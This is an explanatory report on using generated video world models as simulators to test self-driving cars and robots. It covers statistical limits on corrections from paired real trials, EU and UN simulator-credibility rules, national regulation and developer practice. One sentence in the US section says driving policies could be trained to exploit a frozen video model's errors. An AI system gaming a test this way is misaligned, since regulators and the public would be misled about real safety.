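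The 0.983 that Tu and colleagues report is a correlation across six policies. Mistakenly using it in the variance formula would make 90 real trials of one policy seem as informative as about 2,700. If the correlation within scenes were zero, the generated trials would add no information to those 90. Researchers who have paired real and generated trials could report the correlations both across policies and within scenes without running any new tests.

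### When no real trial fails

The correction is least informative for the policies that developers most want to release. Suppose a car completes 100 randomly chosen real drives without a collision, and the generated copies of those drives contain none either. In a million further generated drives, the car collides 10 times. The average correction is zero, so the estimated collision rate is 0.001 per cent.

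A standard error based on these results would be tiny, because the real and generated results never differed. But the 100 real drives contained no collisions, so they cannot show whether the simulator would have reproduced one. The correlation is undefined for the same reason. Let $m$ be the share of cases in which the car really collides but the simulator shows a pass, and $e$ the share in which the simulator shows a false collision. The real collision rate is

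$$p = g + m - e$$

A million generated drives measure $g$ precisely but give no information about $m$. By the rule of three, the 100 real drives give an upper bound on $m$ of about 3 per cent, so the true collision rate could be 3,000 times the estimate.

Badithela and colleagues use intervals that remain valid for small samples, so in this example their method would give a wide interval instead of a misleadingly narrow one. They also tested the method that Luo and colleagues use, which estimates the variance from the sample, and found that its intervals could become less reliable as the number of simulations grew.

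By the rule of three, a developer would need 275 million real miles without a missed death to show from paired drives alone that the simulator misses fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Simulation was supposed to make that much real driving unnecessary, but generating more video does not reduce the number of real miles needed.

A developer can avoid driving those miles only by making an assumption about the failures the simulator misses. For example, if the simulator reproduces 95 per cent of collisions with a soft dummy on a test track, engineers might assume that it also reproduces 95 per cent of motorway crashes with wrong-way drivers. This assumption is premise 6, and testing it would require real motorway crashes.

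## What regulators and safety cases ask of a simulator

Vehicle regulators already have rules for deciding when to trust a simulator. The most detailed are in EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The original 2022 text, on EUR-Lex, distinguishes *verification*, which checks whether a simulator meets its own specification, from *validation*, which checks how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. For example, a simulator that solves the correct braking equation accurately but uses the wrong tyre grip passes verification and fails validation.

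*Credibility* is the broader judgment that a simulator is good enough for a stated purpose. Under the EU rules, it depends on what the simulator can do, how closely it matches real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, how skilled its users must be, and whether it suits the vehicle and the vehicle's intended driving conditions. The assessment sets an "envelope" within which a manufacturer may use simulated results to support approval.

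### Where simulation enters a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* describes it as claims, arguments and supporting evidence that together must show the driving system is free from unreasonable risk.

A manufacturer might claim that a car driving at up to 40 km/h avoids a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead. It would split this into smaller claims: the software detects the pedestrian, the policy brakes soon enough, and the brakes stop the car in the remaining distance. Track tests are good evidence about the brakes. Generated tests could support the claim about the policy, because they can cover thousands of combinations of clothing, light and background.

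The manufacturer then also needs to argue that the simulator is accurate for those combinations. Without that argument, even a million passed tests in generated scenarios add almost nothing to the safety case. The manufacturer doesn't need this argument for a generated failure that engineers have reproduced on a track.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is based on the safety case. Koopman led the original drafting. The standard lists the topics that a safety case must address, including the trustworthiness of the developer's tools, and calls for an independent assessment of the case. It does not set a pass mark or a fixed course of road tests.

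### The EU's credibility assessment

An EU manufacturer that wants to rely on simulation has to write a "simulation handbook" that covers the simulator's purpose, assumptions, and limits. It also lists the scenarios used for validation and the range of each quantity in them, such as speed or distance.

The hardest requirement to satisfy, by far, is that the validation scenarios must be sufficient for the simulator to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". This is very close to premise 6, that agreement on ordinary cases holds for dangerous ones, and the regulation does not explain how to demonstrate it.

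The manufacturer must document the data used for validation and show that they cover what the simulator is supposed to represent. It must also estimate the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, and how far this could shift the results. If the shift is large, the manufacturer must add a safety margin.

A margin could have caught the braking error described earlier, where a generated car stopped in 12.6 metres and a real one needed 14. If track tests show that generated cars stop in up to 10 per cent less distance than real ones, the manufacturer can divide every generated stopping distance by 0.9. The 12.6 metres become 14, and the policy no longer passes the test with a pedestrian 13 metres ahead. The margin accounts only for errors found in the track tests, so one based on dry roads could miss a braking error that appears only on wet roads.

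The regulation suggests measures for comparing a simulator with physical tests, such as detection rates, positions and speeds over time, and the moment braking begins. It sets no required level of agreement. The manufacturer chooses and justifies a threshold, and the approval authority reviews the documents and may run its own physical tests.

The scrutiny a simulator receives depends on how badly people could be hurt if it is wrong and how much its results influence the driving system. Some tools need no credibility assessment. A world model that only suggests which scenes to stage on a track could therefore face a much lighter assessment than one whose results replace track tests.

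The European Commission's research centre, the JRC, published an interpretation of the regulation with a technical appendix on virtual test tools. The Commission also amended the annex containing these rules in a 2026 text on EUR-Lex. A UN regulation, also on EUR-Lex, applies similar credibility principles to driver-assistance systems, where a person remains responsible for the driving.

### How a video model measures up

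Comparison with physical tests is the easiest requirement for a video model to meet, because the comparison needs only the simulator's results, not an account of how it produced them. EU approval already involves suitable track tests, including a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h, and a vehicle ahead braking at 6 m/s² or more. A manufacturer could record each run and generate a copy of it for little more than the cost of the track test itself. In some of the required cut-ins, the car cannot avoid a collision, so the pairs of recorded and generated runs would include some of the real failures that driving studies lack.

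Record-keeping is also manageable. The manufacturer has to store every version of the simulator that produced evidence for approval, and be able to trace each result to its version and settings. For a video model, that means keeping the weights, prompts, starting images and surrounding software. Training data is harder to trace when the model began as Genie 3 or Cosmos, because the car maker did not choose the original training videos. But the regulation's detailed data requirements concern validation. The manufacturer has to explain why it trusts the quality of components from outside suppliers, which it could do without a list of every video.

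#### Outputs that vary

The EU rules allow simulators that involve chance, provided the manufacturer measures how much the results vary and can rerun a test with exactly the same result.

Measuring the variation takes computing time but no new method. If a policy collides in about 10 per cent of one scenario's rollouts, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 rollouts. One processor could generate them in just under two hours at the four-camera speed of OmniDreams.

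An exact rerun is possible in principle, because the "random" noise comes from a program that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. But graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, which can slightly change the result. In a closed loop, these small differences can change an action, which changes the next image and can affect later actions. To prevent this, engineers may have to make the calculations run in the same order each time, which usually slows generation.

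Two policies tested in a video world model with the same seed may still face different driver behavior. In a conventional traffic simulator, a seed can set the following driver's reaction time to 1.2 seconds whatever the ego vehicle does. In a video model, the same noise combined with a different action may produce a more attentive driver. A developer could then conclude that one policy is better when it only faced more attentive drivers, unless the developer compares averages over many seeds.

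#### Equations that describe noise, not braking

Verification under the EU rules includes looking for errors in the code, estimating numerical errors and, where possible, comparing results with exact solutions. Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* describes how the simulation company rFpro verifies its product, checking simulated light, fog and cloud against theory.

A video model also has equations, and engineers can partly check how accurately they are solved. If the model removes noise in many small steps, engineers can double the number of steps and see whether the video changes. But the equations describe how noise turns into video and have no term for tyre grip, so even a perfectly accurate solution can show a car stopping too soon.

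The EU rules also require the manufacturer to identify the parameters that most affect the results. In a physics engine, an engineer can raise tyre grip by 5 per cent and measure the change in stopping distance. With a video model, the engineer would learn very little from changing one of its billions of weights, and can learn more by varying the inputs, for instance by moving a box on the map or rewording the prompt, and recording how often the verdict changes.

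The regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches to address uncertainty in the model's structure. NVIDIA's comparison of OmniDreams with NuRec is a partial example, since it changed only the source of the images.

Older approval rules are harder for generative world models to meet. *Conditions for the Use of Virtual Testing Methods*, part of the general rules for approving vehicles, requires the manufacturer to supply a mathematical model that reflects the complexity of the structure under test. A file of network weights is literally a mathematical model, but an assessor could not read it the way they would read the equations for a bumper.

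A hybrid simulator avoids much of this difficulty. The EU rules let a manufacturer validate the vehicle model, the sensor model and the environment separately before testing them together. With OmniDreams, engineers could verify AlpaSim's braking equations in the usual way and treat the video model as a sensor model.

#### A scope that is hard to state

The limits of a conventional simulator are mostly numerical, such as speeds up to 60 km/h on dry asphalt. A hybrid simulator can use similar limits for speeds, gaps, distance from the recorded path and rollout length. Appearance has no such scale, so if a manufacturer has validated "light snow" and "dusk", nobody can tell from those limits alone whether "light snow at dusk" is also covered.

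The manufacturer could partly solve this by permitting only a fixed list of prompts and validating each combination. Or it could adapt the measure of unfamiliarity that Majumdar and colleagues used for robots, and exclude scenes that are too unlike the validated ones. Either approach would rule out the tornado and the elephant, since no physical test exists for comparison. Developers most often advertise generated video with events like these, which are the least likely to qualify as evidence.

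#### Retraining

When engineers change the tyre model in a conventional simulator, they can usually keep the camera model's validation results. Retraining a video model can change every weight, and therefore how any scene looks. The EU rules let manufacturers carry over results from earlier assessments, but after retraining they would have little reason to trust those results. Switching to a faster decoder or a new type of processor can also alter the images, so these changes need checking too.

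A manufacturer can revalidate a retrained simulator without returning to the track if it keeps an old version of the driving software and recordings of that version's real test runs. After each retraining, it runs the old software in the new simulator and compares the results with the recordings, which takes only computing time. Engineers may gradually tune the simulator to the recordings they use most, so they should keep some back for the final check.

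### The rules in different countries

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where countries agree common vehicle rules. In 2024, a working group there received UNECE's *Draft provisions for virtual testing credibility assessment* (2024), which turned earlier safety guidelines into proposed legal requirements for simulators. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, with China, Japan, Europe and the United States voting in favour. (NHTSA is the US road safety regulator.)

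The two sets are now called Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. They belong to different treaties, and neither applies automatically everywhere.

- Under the treaty for the global regulation, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains, each country starts its own process for adopting all or part of the text. A country that decides it cannot do so notifies the forum in writing and gives its reasons.
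- Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to member countries on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both require manufacturers to show that their virtual test tools meet what UN News (2026) calls "strict credibility criteria". The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes simulation, track tests and road tests as the draft's main methods of validation. London reads the same draft as requiring manufacturers to document their simulator's scope, assumptions and numerical errors, and to explain any mismatch with real results. The draft sets no particular level of fidelity and requires only that quality be in proportion to the risk. London's employer sells simulators and has an interest in stressing their importance, but this reading matches the pattern of the EU rules.

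UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers the credibility of simulation in more detail. The forum's meeting records show that the regulations rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after launch than on fixed tests with pass marks. A credible simulator therefore matters more than it would under standard track tests. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for possible adoption of the guidance.

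Regulators are already working on a second phase. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks documents from these meetings, lists credibility and testing among the topics. It also summarises a paper in which Japan raises concerns about driving software that uses a single AI model for the whole task, including that its behaviour is hard to reproduce and the cause of an accident is hard to find. A video model has the same weaknesses, so when such software fails in a generated test, investigators may have to examine two opaque networks.

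In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025, the government said it planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027. The Act doesn't set an accuracy requirement for simulators, so any such requirement would have to come from the regulations and guidance made under it.

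American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority approves driving software before it goes on the road. NHTSA began work on performance standards for automated driving in March 2026. By law, those standards must be objective, and a manufacturer must be able to tell whether its vehicle meets them. Regulators could meet the objectivity requirement for a test in generated video by freezing one version of a video model, with fixed random seeds, for everyone to use. But developers could then train driving policies that exploit that model's errors, as controllers have done in other learned simulators.

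NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods, with public comments open until 31 July 2027. Congress has not settled on a national framework and is still debating safety standards and how far federal law should override state law, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

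The closest thing to a federal approval is an exemption from existing standards. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced one for Zoox, which may deploy up to 2,500 of its robotaxis a year for two years. NHTSA's notice exempts the vehicle from parts of eight safety standards. The exemption does not constitute official acceptance of any simulator.

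China's representative told the UN forum in January 2026 that the country was preparing a national regulation based on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. A developer that sells in both China and Europe may therefore be able to reuse much, but probably not all, of its validation work.

### What developers have said about release decisions

Waymo has published more than most developers about how it decides that software is ready. Its 2023 paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, by Favarò and colleagues, treats simulation as one source of evidence alongside track tests and public roads. It assesses the credibility of the argument separately from that of the evidence, so good simulation results do not make up for a badly constructed argument. In 2025, Favarò and colleagues published guidelines for approving a software release. The criteria include performance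 in collision-avoidance tests and predicted collision risk, both of which Waymo assesses partly in simulation.

Both papers came out before Waymo announced its World Model, so they do not show how much weight the company gives to generated video. In the announcement, Waymo says the generated scenarios create "a more rigorous safety benchmark", but does not connect them to a release decision or to approval by any authority.

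Baidu calls its world model an "examiner", but Gasgoo reports that the company still tests each software version on real roads before release and needs a new round of validation for every new city or enlarged service area. Baidu hopes to move much of that cost and risk into simulation, which suggests that it has not yet done so.

Wayve and NVIDIA also promote generated video for testing. None of the four companies appears to have said publicly that a test result from generated video counted toward a particular release or approval. They may use such results internally, and would have commercial reasons not to publish the details.

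### Rules for robots

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, requires the people who design and install a robot to assess its risks and check that the protective measures work. For robots that share space with people, the contact limits are for force and pressure, which engineers measure with instruments. Generated video does not provide these measurements, but it could help engineers find situations in which contact happens, which they could then reproduce with a real robot to measure the force.

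From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess certain machinery in which a self-evolving, machine-learning component performs a safety function. A learned policy that folds laundry may fall outside this requirement if separate, conventional software limits the arm's speed and force. This also simplifies the manufacturer's safety argument, because the limits hold however the policy behaves. But a force limit does not stop a household robot from putting plastic on a stove. Generated tests are most useful for this type of mistake.

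### Whether a generated pass should count

Supporters of using generated tests as evidence can point out that every safety test uses a substitute, such as a soft dummy for a child or a dry test track for a wet city street. Regulators accept these substitutes within known limits, and the EU rules likewise accept any simulator whose manufacturer can state its scope and demonstrate its accuracy. Excluding generated video altogether would also leave some dangers with no test evidence.

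Critics reply that this arrangement works only where physical tests are possible. Koopman's question about ground truth is hardest to answer for a wrong-way driver at motorway speed, because no one has real outcomes to compare with the simulated ones. The manufacturer also selects the validation scenarios and the threshold, and has a strong incentive to choose ones that its simulator passes. On this view, engineers should use generated tests only to decide which scenes to stage in real tests and which faults to look for.

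Much of the disagreement disappears when the claim is specific. A manufacturer could compare how its software detects a dummy in real and generated snow, then reasonably use generated tests to cover more coats, hats and backgrounds. It has no comparable basis for claiming that its car avoids wrong-way drivers at 110 km/h. The critics' point about incentives applies to both claims and is a good reason for authorities to choose some validation scenes themselves and keep them secret until the test.

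Reporting after launch could provide further evidence. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to notify authorities of serious collisions without delay, and to report every year on whether the vehicle performs consistently with its assessment before launch. If manufacturers also had to reconstruct each serious collision in the approved version of the simulator, authorities would learn how often it reproduces real crashes.
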